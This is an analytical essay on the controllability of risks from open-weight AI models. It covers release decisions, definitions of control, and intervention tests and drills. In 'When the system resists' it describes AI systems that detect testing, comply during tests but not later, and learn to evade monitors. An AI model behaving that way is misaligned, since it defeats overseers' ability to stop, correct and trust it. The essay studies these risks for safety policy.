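Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose people expect 100 serious attacks a year, and regulators accept any release that raises the number by less than 5%. Twelve developers in turn publish models that each raise it by 3%. Every release passes, but the expected number of attacks is now

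$$100 \times 1.03^{12} \approx 143$$

The numbers are invented, but Wallace and colleagues share the concern that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single one standing out. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

The gap also gives defenders time. If a hosted model learns to find a new kind of software flaw in January, open models might do the same in May. Four months is long enough for a large software company to write and distribute a fix. It is probably too short for a hospital network to replace its old equipment, and far too short for most countries to pass a law on DNA orders or build a vaccine factory.

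Defenders may get less than the full four months to prepare. The gap starts when a closed model acquires an ability, but defenders may not hear about it until much later. A company can help by giving them early access. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos model from general release because of concerns about hacking but made it available to selected organisations. Defenders lose some of this time if companies hide what their models can do or if open models catch up faster.

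The gpt-oss results also look dated. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it was already treating one hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Even if open-weight models trail hosted ones by a year, one has probably come close to that level by October 2026. The tests showed that one model was acceptable by OpenAI's standards at the time, and they don't cover its successors.

### Control through the decision to publish

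A developer exercises control when it decides which weights to publish, even if it can't control them afterward. If it could predict the harm accurately and withheld every model whose harm would exceed the limit, the risk from its releases would be controllable even if premises 2 and 3 were both true.

Tse and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure. They ask where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what the most capable attacker could make it do, and how much harm society can absorb. A developer considers the four answers together and places the model in one of three zones.

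| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others modify for harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, give access to vetted researchers, or host the model while evaluation continues |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend the release |

The boundaries are stricter for released weights than for a hosted model. A provider could manage some abilities with monitoring and account checks, but those abilities may put the same model in a higher zone if the developer intends to publish it. Judging by OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b would presumably have been in the green zone in 2025. GLM-5.3 followed the yellow route.

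The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because most of its measures work only while the developer decides who has the model, and they stop working once it publishes the weights. A yellow model is therefore safe to publish only if something has changed since it was classified. For example, tests may have shown that the model is less dangerous than people feared, defenders may have prepared, or the developer may have found a safeguard that still works after release. Otherwise, the developer has only delayed the problem, although the delay has some value if people use it to learn.

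The decision also relies on tests that may miss some of a model's abilities. After extensive testing in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that a clear answer about the next level of danger "may soon be difficult or impossible". If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues say the response must shift to the wider ecosystem, which means relying on the people in premise 3.

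A developer also controls only its own decision about release. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic, which flagged its hosted model Opus 4 in 2025 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping people make weapons, with DeepSeek, which published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous. But if ten companies can build a model and nine decide not to publish its weights, the tenth can still make them public.

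### Which premise each side disputes

People who think nobody can contain a released model accept all three premises, at least for very capable models. Even if most users are harmless, one competent group can remove a model's safeguards for everybody. The files last indefinitely, while hardware and retraining methods improve. A publisher is therefore betting, based on tests that can't establish safety, that nobody will ever find a catastrophic use for the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

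Casper and colleagues provide much of the evidence for the view that risks from released weights are uncontrollable, but they don't draw that conclusion. They list 16 open technical problems and argue for working on them. The view is strongest for harms like a pandemic, where even one success is too many. It is too broad when applied to every harm. It would then also count the risks from personal computers as uncontrollable, because computers help criminals too and nobody can recall them.

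Supporters of tiered release think premise 3 is true of some models and false of others, so they focus on telling the two apart before publication. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model only when credible evidence shows that people can effectively mitigate its risks. More capable models would face stricter conditions, and the weights of some would go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank limits access to its medical data to approved scientists. Özcan and colleagues think waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake, since the dangerous model would already be public by then. They also accept that some models may never qualify for publication, which would leave most of the world without them.

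This is a sensible response to a premise that varies from model to model, but it needs shared standards, and none have been commonly adopted yet. Weights shared only with verified researchers may also leak, as LLaMA 1's did. A model that can do work for a thief is more useful to him than a database of medical records, so the temptation to steal it would be greater.

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, disputes premise 3 more directly in *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay on his site dri.es. He argues that open weights distribute control instead of eliminating it. A model may write a command to delete a database, but whoever built the product decides whether the command can run, whether a person must approve it and whether anyone can undo it. He would make each party responsible for what it controls: developers for testing and release, distributors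 for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Governments already regulate drink-driving this way, with separate rules for drivers and for the bars that serve them.

The scheme suits accidents and careless products very well. It does less about a criminal who builds his own tool, because he is then the product builder, the user and the person who sets the permissions. Buytaert allows for this by letting governments block a release in exceptional cases, if they have clear evidence on two points:

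- Releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools.
- Blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, and wouldn't just shift access to another country or channel.

Both conditions are reasonable aims, but governments may rarely be able to show in time that a model meets them. Evidence about the first may become clear only after people have used the model, and the second is not met whenever a foreign competitor is about to publish something similar. A government that applied the test literally could end up permitting every release in a race that it wanted everyone to stop.

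Brooks thinks precaution has already gone too far. He denies premise 3, because many parties besides the developer can reduce harm, but he mainly objects to where the burden of proof falls. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't mitigate, though he would accept compulsory outside testing before release. He thinks a risk estimate should count for less when people have little confidence in it. Keeping the best models closed has a fairly predictable drawback, because businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential technology from a few companies and couldn't inspect it. Brooks used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which is responsible for the image generator Stable Diffusion, so he has worked for one side of the dispute.

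People disagree less about this than the public argument suggests. According to Buytaert, the July letter defending open weights has over 230 signatories, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported compulsory testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

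People disagree more sharply about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that claim is less certain now. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.6 came six months later, and if open models trail by four months, ones of similar general ability would have arrived around June 2026. Brooks could fairly answer that failing to rule out a danger isn't evidence of it. In July, Buytaert still knew of no public evidence that an open model had made catastrophic harm much easier, though he expected that one eventually would.

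## What a workable definition of controllability requires

Two people can agree on every fact about a released model and still disagree about whether its risk is controllable, if one is asking what the publisher can do and the other is asking what banks and police can do. Some epidemic researchers avoid a similar problem with the phrase "under control" by defining their terms. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* simulated outbreaks that each started with 20 infected people. It counted an outbreak as controlled if new cases stopped before the total reached 10,000, and it assumed that 90% of people identified as infected would comply with isolation. Readers can see what is being claimed, even if they think 10,000 cases is too many or 90% is too optimistic.

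AI has no equivalent. The list below combines elements from published accounts of control. It is not an established standard, and others might reasonably divide it up differently.

### What to specify

A definition has to name a controller, and being nominally in charge isn't enough to make someone one. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver inside. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Nyholm (2022) writes that the driver seems not to have had enough control over the car to prevent the accident. Nyholm divides control into several aspects, including whether a thing follows a person's wishes and whether the person can understand, monitor, intervene in and stop it. Several people may each have some of these abilities without anyone having enough of them. If people share control, the definition should specify who is responsible for what.

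The *thing controlled* may be access to a model, the model's behaviour or the resulting harm. Suppose a regulator asks a company whether its new model is under control. The head of security says yes, because nobody has stolen the weights. The engineer who runs the model says no, because it ignored an instruction last night. The company's insurer cares only whether anyone will make a claim for harm. The two answers may both be right because they concern different things, so the regulator needs to specify whether it is asking about access, behaviour or harm.

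A risk can also be controllable by one *means* and not by another. Isolating people with symptoms may be enough to stop an outbreak, but according to *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, it isn't enough by itself if the disease spreads easily and a large share of infections comes from people with few symptoms. Vaccines might still control such a disease. Similarly, someone who calls a released model uncontrollable may be thinking only of what its publisher could do by closing accounts.

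Without a *limit*, people can describe the same result as a success or a failure. An outbreak that ends at 9,000 cases is controlled by the modellers' standard, but it wouldn't be if they had set the limit at 5,000.

Whether a risk counts as controllable can depend on the *time allowed*. According to a February 2020 modelling study by Hellewell, summarised in the review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, isolation and contact tracing alone would not control an outbreak within three months in most plausible scenarios, but they might help to do so over a longer period. A definition also needs to specify when the time starts. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in looks prompt if measured from the last alert, but slow if measured from the agents' first message.

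The expense or side effects of an intervention can stop people from using it. Suppose a hospital can take just a minute to switch off the AI system that assigns its beds, but would then have to turn ambulances away until morning. The night manager will probably let a misbehaving system keep running, so the switch gives the hospital less control than it appears to. A definition should therefore state the greatest expense and the worst side effects the controller is prepared to accept.

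*Reliability* is how often the means of control have to work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin and colleagues, leaves the required level to whoever sets the goal, and gives the example of computer equipment that has to be running 95% of the time. A stop command that works 95% of the time may be good enough for a chatbot that writes advertisements. But if a bank has to use it 1,000 times a year on agents that transfer money, it will fail to stop them about 50 times.

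Finally, control holds only under certain *conditions*. Nyholm calls control more robust when it holds across a wider range of circumstances. For example, a skilled driver can handle a car in bad weather and when tired. The contact-tracing review also describes work by Keeling in which tracing 71% of contacts was enough to make an epidemic shrink. But Keeling assumed that tracers would reach those contacts before they infected anyone else, so tracing the same 71% more slowly would be less effective.

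For an AI system, the conditions include what it can do and is allowed to do. Stix and colleagues recommend examining where people use a system, what resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, and what permissions it has. An agent that is easy to stop while it only reads files might be much harder to stop once it can rent servers. The conditions should also state whether anyone, including the system itself, is trying to make control fail.

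A complete claim then has this form:

> Controller *C* can keep *X* within limit *L* by means *M*, within time *T*, at a cost of at most *K*, with probability at least *R*, under conditions *S*.

This invented claim may be false, but somebody could check it: "In at least 99% of incidents, the provider of a hosted shopping agent can cut off the agent's payment access within an hour of the first unauthorised purchase, even if a customer tries to prevent it, and so keep unauthorised purchases below $10,000 with no more than a day of lost service."

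The provider has to meet all the requirements at once. It could easily reach 99% by switching off the whole service for a week at the slightest suspicion, or keep the service running by ignoring most alerts. Testing disruption and reliability separately wouldn't reveal this trade-off.

### How four definitions compare

The table scores four definitions from earlier in the report, together with their accompanying terms. "Yes" means the definition settles the item, "partly" means it mentions the item but leaves it open, and "no" means it doesn't address the item.

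| | ISO/IEC | EU Code of Practice | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *Reframing AI Loss of Control* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it defines | Controllability | Loss of control | Loss of control | Being in control |
| Controller | Yes, an authorised human or another external agent | Partly, "humans" | Partly, "anyone" | Yes, whoever sets the goal |
| Thing controlled | Yes, how a system functions | Yes, a model | Yes, the operation of AI systems | Yes, the goal |
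| Means | Yes, instructions that the system carries out | Partly, directing, modifying or shutting down | No | Partly, any system that would achieve the goal |
| Limit | No | No | No | Partly, if the goal includes one |
| Time allowed | Partly, "reasonable" limits for transfers | No | No | No |
| Cost | Partly, defined but without a maximum | No | Partly, "extremely costly" | No |
| Reliability | No | Partly, "reliably" | No | Partly, "reliably" |
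| Conditions | No | Partly, examples such as deception | No | Partly, enough capacity to counteract disturbances |

Some of these scores are judgement calls, and the comparison is a little unfair because two of the definitions describe *loss* of control and weren't meant to define adequate control. But none of the four states a maximum harm or a deadline for stopping the harm. Which omissions matter depends on how people want to use the definition.

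An engineer designing a stop mechanism needs to know how quickly it must work, how reliably, and under what conditions. The ISO/IEC specification covers every kind of automated AI system, and no single set of values would suit both a lawn mower and a power station, so it makes sense to leave these values to the designer. This becomes dangerous only if the designer doesn't set them either but still claims to follow the specification.

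In law, the controller and the limit matter most, because a court has to decide who failed to do what. The Code's vague reference to "humans" causes few problems here, because the Code is addressed to the companies that provide models. It is harder to decide whether a company has lost the ability to direct a model "reliably" if one instruction in 200 fails. Lawmakers often choose such words so that regulators and courts can adapt them to cases nobody foresaw, but this means companies can't be sure beforehand whether they comply.

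Forecasters need an event that everyone will recognise if it happens. Suppose two of them each give a 10% chance of an AI loss of control in 2027. If one means agents that disobey and the other means a system that nobody can ever stop, they disagree greatly about the risk. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions can lead people to raise false alarms and misjudge early warning signs. They also note that the Code and the international report imply different timelines, which would make sense if the Code covers milder events. For forecasting, the worst gap in the report's definition is that it gives no figure for "extremely costly".

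### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model starts to cause harm at a steady rate of $r$ units a day. The controller intervenes, and with probability $p$ the harm stops after $t$ days. Otherwise it continues for the whole period under consideration, which lasts $H$ days. Then

$$\text{expected harm} = r \times \bigl[\,p \times t + (1 - p) \times H\,\bigr]$$

Let the period be a year and the limit 50 units. The provider of a hosted model has a 95% chance of stopping the harm in three days. With a released model, various other parties have a 60% chance of stopping it in 120 days. If each model does one unit of harm a day,

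$$\text{hosted: } 1 \times [0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 365] = 21.1$$

$$\text{released: } 1 \times [0.6 \times 120 + 0.4 \times 365] = 218$$

Only the risk from the hosted model is controllable by this standard. If the released model did a fifth as much harm per day, because it was less capable or because defenders were better prepared, its expected harm would be 43.6. Its risk would then also count as controllable, even though the model would be no easier to stop.

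Most of the hosted model's 21.1 units come from the 5% of cases in which the intervention fails. If the provider responded in one day instead of three, it would cut the total by about two units. If it raised its chance of success from 95% to 99%, the total would fall to 6.6. A provider with these numbers should therefore make its response more reliable before making it faster.

The average also doesn't show how often each model exceeds the limit. When the intervention on the hosted model fails, the harm reaches 365 units, so the provider stays within the limit only 95% of the time. Someone who requires 99% would have to call the risk uncontrollable. The less harmful released model does 73 units of harm when the intervention fails, so it has a 40% chance of exceeding the limit despite its acceptable average.

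The length of the period also matters, because released files don't expire. Over two years, with the limit still at 50, the expected harm from the less harmful released model would be 72.8, so it would no longer pass. The hosted model's would be about 39, so it would still pass.

The formula counts reparable and irreparable harm equally. It also assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, but thieves who copy a database do most of the damage in the first hour, and a program that spreads by itself may do more damage each day. It leaves out the downsides of intervening and the benefits of the model. Anyone using it for a real decision would at least have to set a separate limit for irreparable harm.

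### Testing whether somebody has control

A claim of control needs evidence. ISO/IEC notes that people can test how effective control is, and calls for both verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system works as specified, while validation checks whether the specification meets people's needs. A mechanism specified to halt an agent within ten seconds would pass verification if it did so, but it would fail validation if the agent could empty a bank account in five seconds.

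The most direct evidence comes from intervention tests. A tester could give an agent a long, harmless task, order it to stop at a random moment, and record how long it took to stop, what it left running, and how much of its work somebody could undo. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues define interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. They make whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects.

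Testers should also try measures milder than a full stop, because an operator who has only a kill switch may hesitate to use it. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM that starts with slowing an agent's tool use, moves to isolating sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch.

The number of tests limits what anyone can claim. If a stop command works in every one of $n$ independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its true reliability is at least $R$ when

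$$R^n \le 0.05$$

Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row, and showing 99% reliability with the same confidence takes 299. Ten successful demonstrations for a regulator are therefore weak evidence of such reliability. Even 299 successes support the claim only for conditions like those tested.

Intervention tests show whether the mechanism works, but people also have to decide to use it. When OpenAI's staff let the agents' test continue despite the alert in June, a perfect stop button wouldn't have helped. An unannounced drill could reveal this sort of weakness by staging a harmless incident at night or on a holiday and measuring the time from the first simulated harm until the system stops. A drill should include some false alarms, since people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them. Bengio and colleagues mention research on attacks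 that exploit this fatigue.

Drills for released weights have to involve more parties. A publisher could release a harmless test model, ask sharing sites and hosting companies to remove it, and count how many copies were still available after a week. Banks and hospitals could rehearse an attack by a model that nobody can switch off. These exercises would replace some of the guesses in the formula above with measurements, though they wouldn't show what a determined criminal can do with a private copy.

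Test results also go out of date, because an agent that works for months accumulates memories and outside information and may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. Bengio and colleagues want monitoring for such drift to run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. For the same reason, intervention tests may also need to be repeated after an agent gets new tools or permissions.

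Real incidents test controllability in a way that drills can't, because nobody designed them to be manageable. But there are few of them, and companies may never notice or report the ones they handled worst. Bengio and colleagues suggest that AI companies share incident reports the way competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. One successful recovery is weak evidence, but a record of many incidents, including near misses, would show how long recovery usually takes and how often it fails.

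### When the system resists

When an AI system stops on command, a tester may not know whether the command would have stopped it whatever it was doing, or whether it stopped because it had learned to comply. A cooperative system stops in either case, so the tester can tell the two apart only when a system works against the command.

This undermines the calculation in the previous section, which assumes that the tests are a fair sample of later use. A system that resists could comply during tests and not afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now often detect when they are being tested, so the results are less trustworthy. 299 successes therefore no longer rule out a hidden intention to resist, though the finding doesn't show that any particular model has one. Failures are more informative than successes, since a system that ignores a stop command in a test shows that the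 command isn't sufficient.

Developers can respond by relying less on compliance. If they can stop an agent by means outside its reach, such as a separate system that cuts off its computing power, its willingness to stop matters less. Testers can also have skilled people, or another AI system, play the part of an agent that wants to continue. Such tests show whether control holds against that particular opponent, but they provide little evidence about a more capable one. Anyone making a careful claim of control would therefore state how capable the opponent was and treat the claim as expired when a much stronger model arrives.

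Monitoring has a related weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that training a system to satisfy its monitor may make the monitor less reliable, because the system can learn to avoid detection without changing what it does. The developer could then see fewer alerts even as its control declined.

### Objections

"Controllable" is a meaningful word even though a risk can be controllable by one party and not by another, or controllable this year and not next year. Many useful words are relative in this way. Whether a house is affordable, for example, depends on the buyer's income, the interest rate and the length of the loan. Once these are fixed, whether he can afford the house is a matter of fact, and he can be badly wrong about it.

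According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec reject talk of control, arguing that outsiders can disturb a complex system such as a country's politics but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that people would then lack words to distinguish a situation they can steer, however imperfectly, from one they can't. That seems right, and anyone deciding whether to publish a model needs this distinction.

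The objection is right that whoever fills in the blanks can choose convenient values. A company could promise control with a limit so high that no plausible incident would exceed it, and a campaigner could set the limit at zero. The schema can't prevent either, but it makes the choice visible. This is also a reason for the limit to be set by someone other than the party that has to keep it.

People mostly can't know these numbers for harms that have never happened. Barrett and colleagues report that some researchers think probabilistic methods can't apply to loss of control in complex systems that include AI. However, people don't always need exact numbers. In the invented example, the released model with one unit of harm a day would exceed the limit of 50 whatever the value of $p$, because even an intervention that always worked would take 120 days. The hosted model passes whenever $p$ is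 above about 87%, so its provider needs to know only whether $p$ is above that level.

Barrett and colleagues use a method that doesn't depend on probabilities. They model a controller, the sensors that inform it, the actuators that carry out its decisions, the process it controls, and the delays between them, then look for ways each could fail. They can find that nobody would see a problem in time, but not how likely the problem is. They leave systems in which no single party is the controller for later work, though such systems are common once weights are public.

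For an engineered pandemic, even the rough size of $r$ may be unknown. In that case, nobody has shown the risk to be controllable, which is a weaker claim than saying that it is uncontrollable. People still have to decide what to do in the meantime, and even with a better definition, that decision would depend on how they weigh a possible catastrophe against the benefits they would give up.

*Control isn't always good.* Nyholm argues that its value depends on "who is controlling whom or what". People admire self-control, and he thinks an organisation that controls its AI systems may be exercising a form of it. But controlling another person is usually wrong. He doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks a robot that looks and acts like a human can symbolise one, so wanting complete control over it would represent something bad. Leaving such robots uncontrolled would be unsafe,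 however, so he suggests not building them without a very strong reason.

According to Chin and colleagues, Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. This answers much of the worry, because few people object when an employer or a teacher has considerable control over others within the limits of the job. The schema requires no more than that, since a controller can keep a robot from injuring anyone without dictating its every movement.

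Nyholm's question is also useful for thinking about bad controllers, a problem that has little to do with humanlike robots. Barrett and colleagues test their method on a fictional national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Better control helps the agency achieve its aims, but if those aims are oppressive, the people it monitors would be safer if the agents malfunctioned.

Controllability measures someone's power, but not whether they should have it. This is partly why supporters of open weights don't see the publisher's loss of control as purely a drawback.
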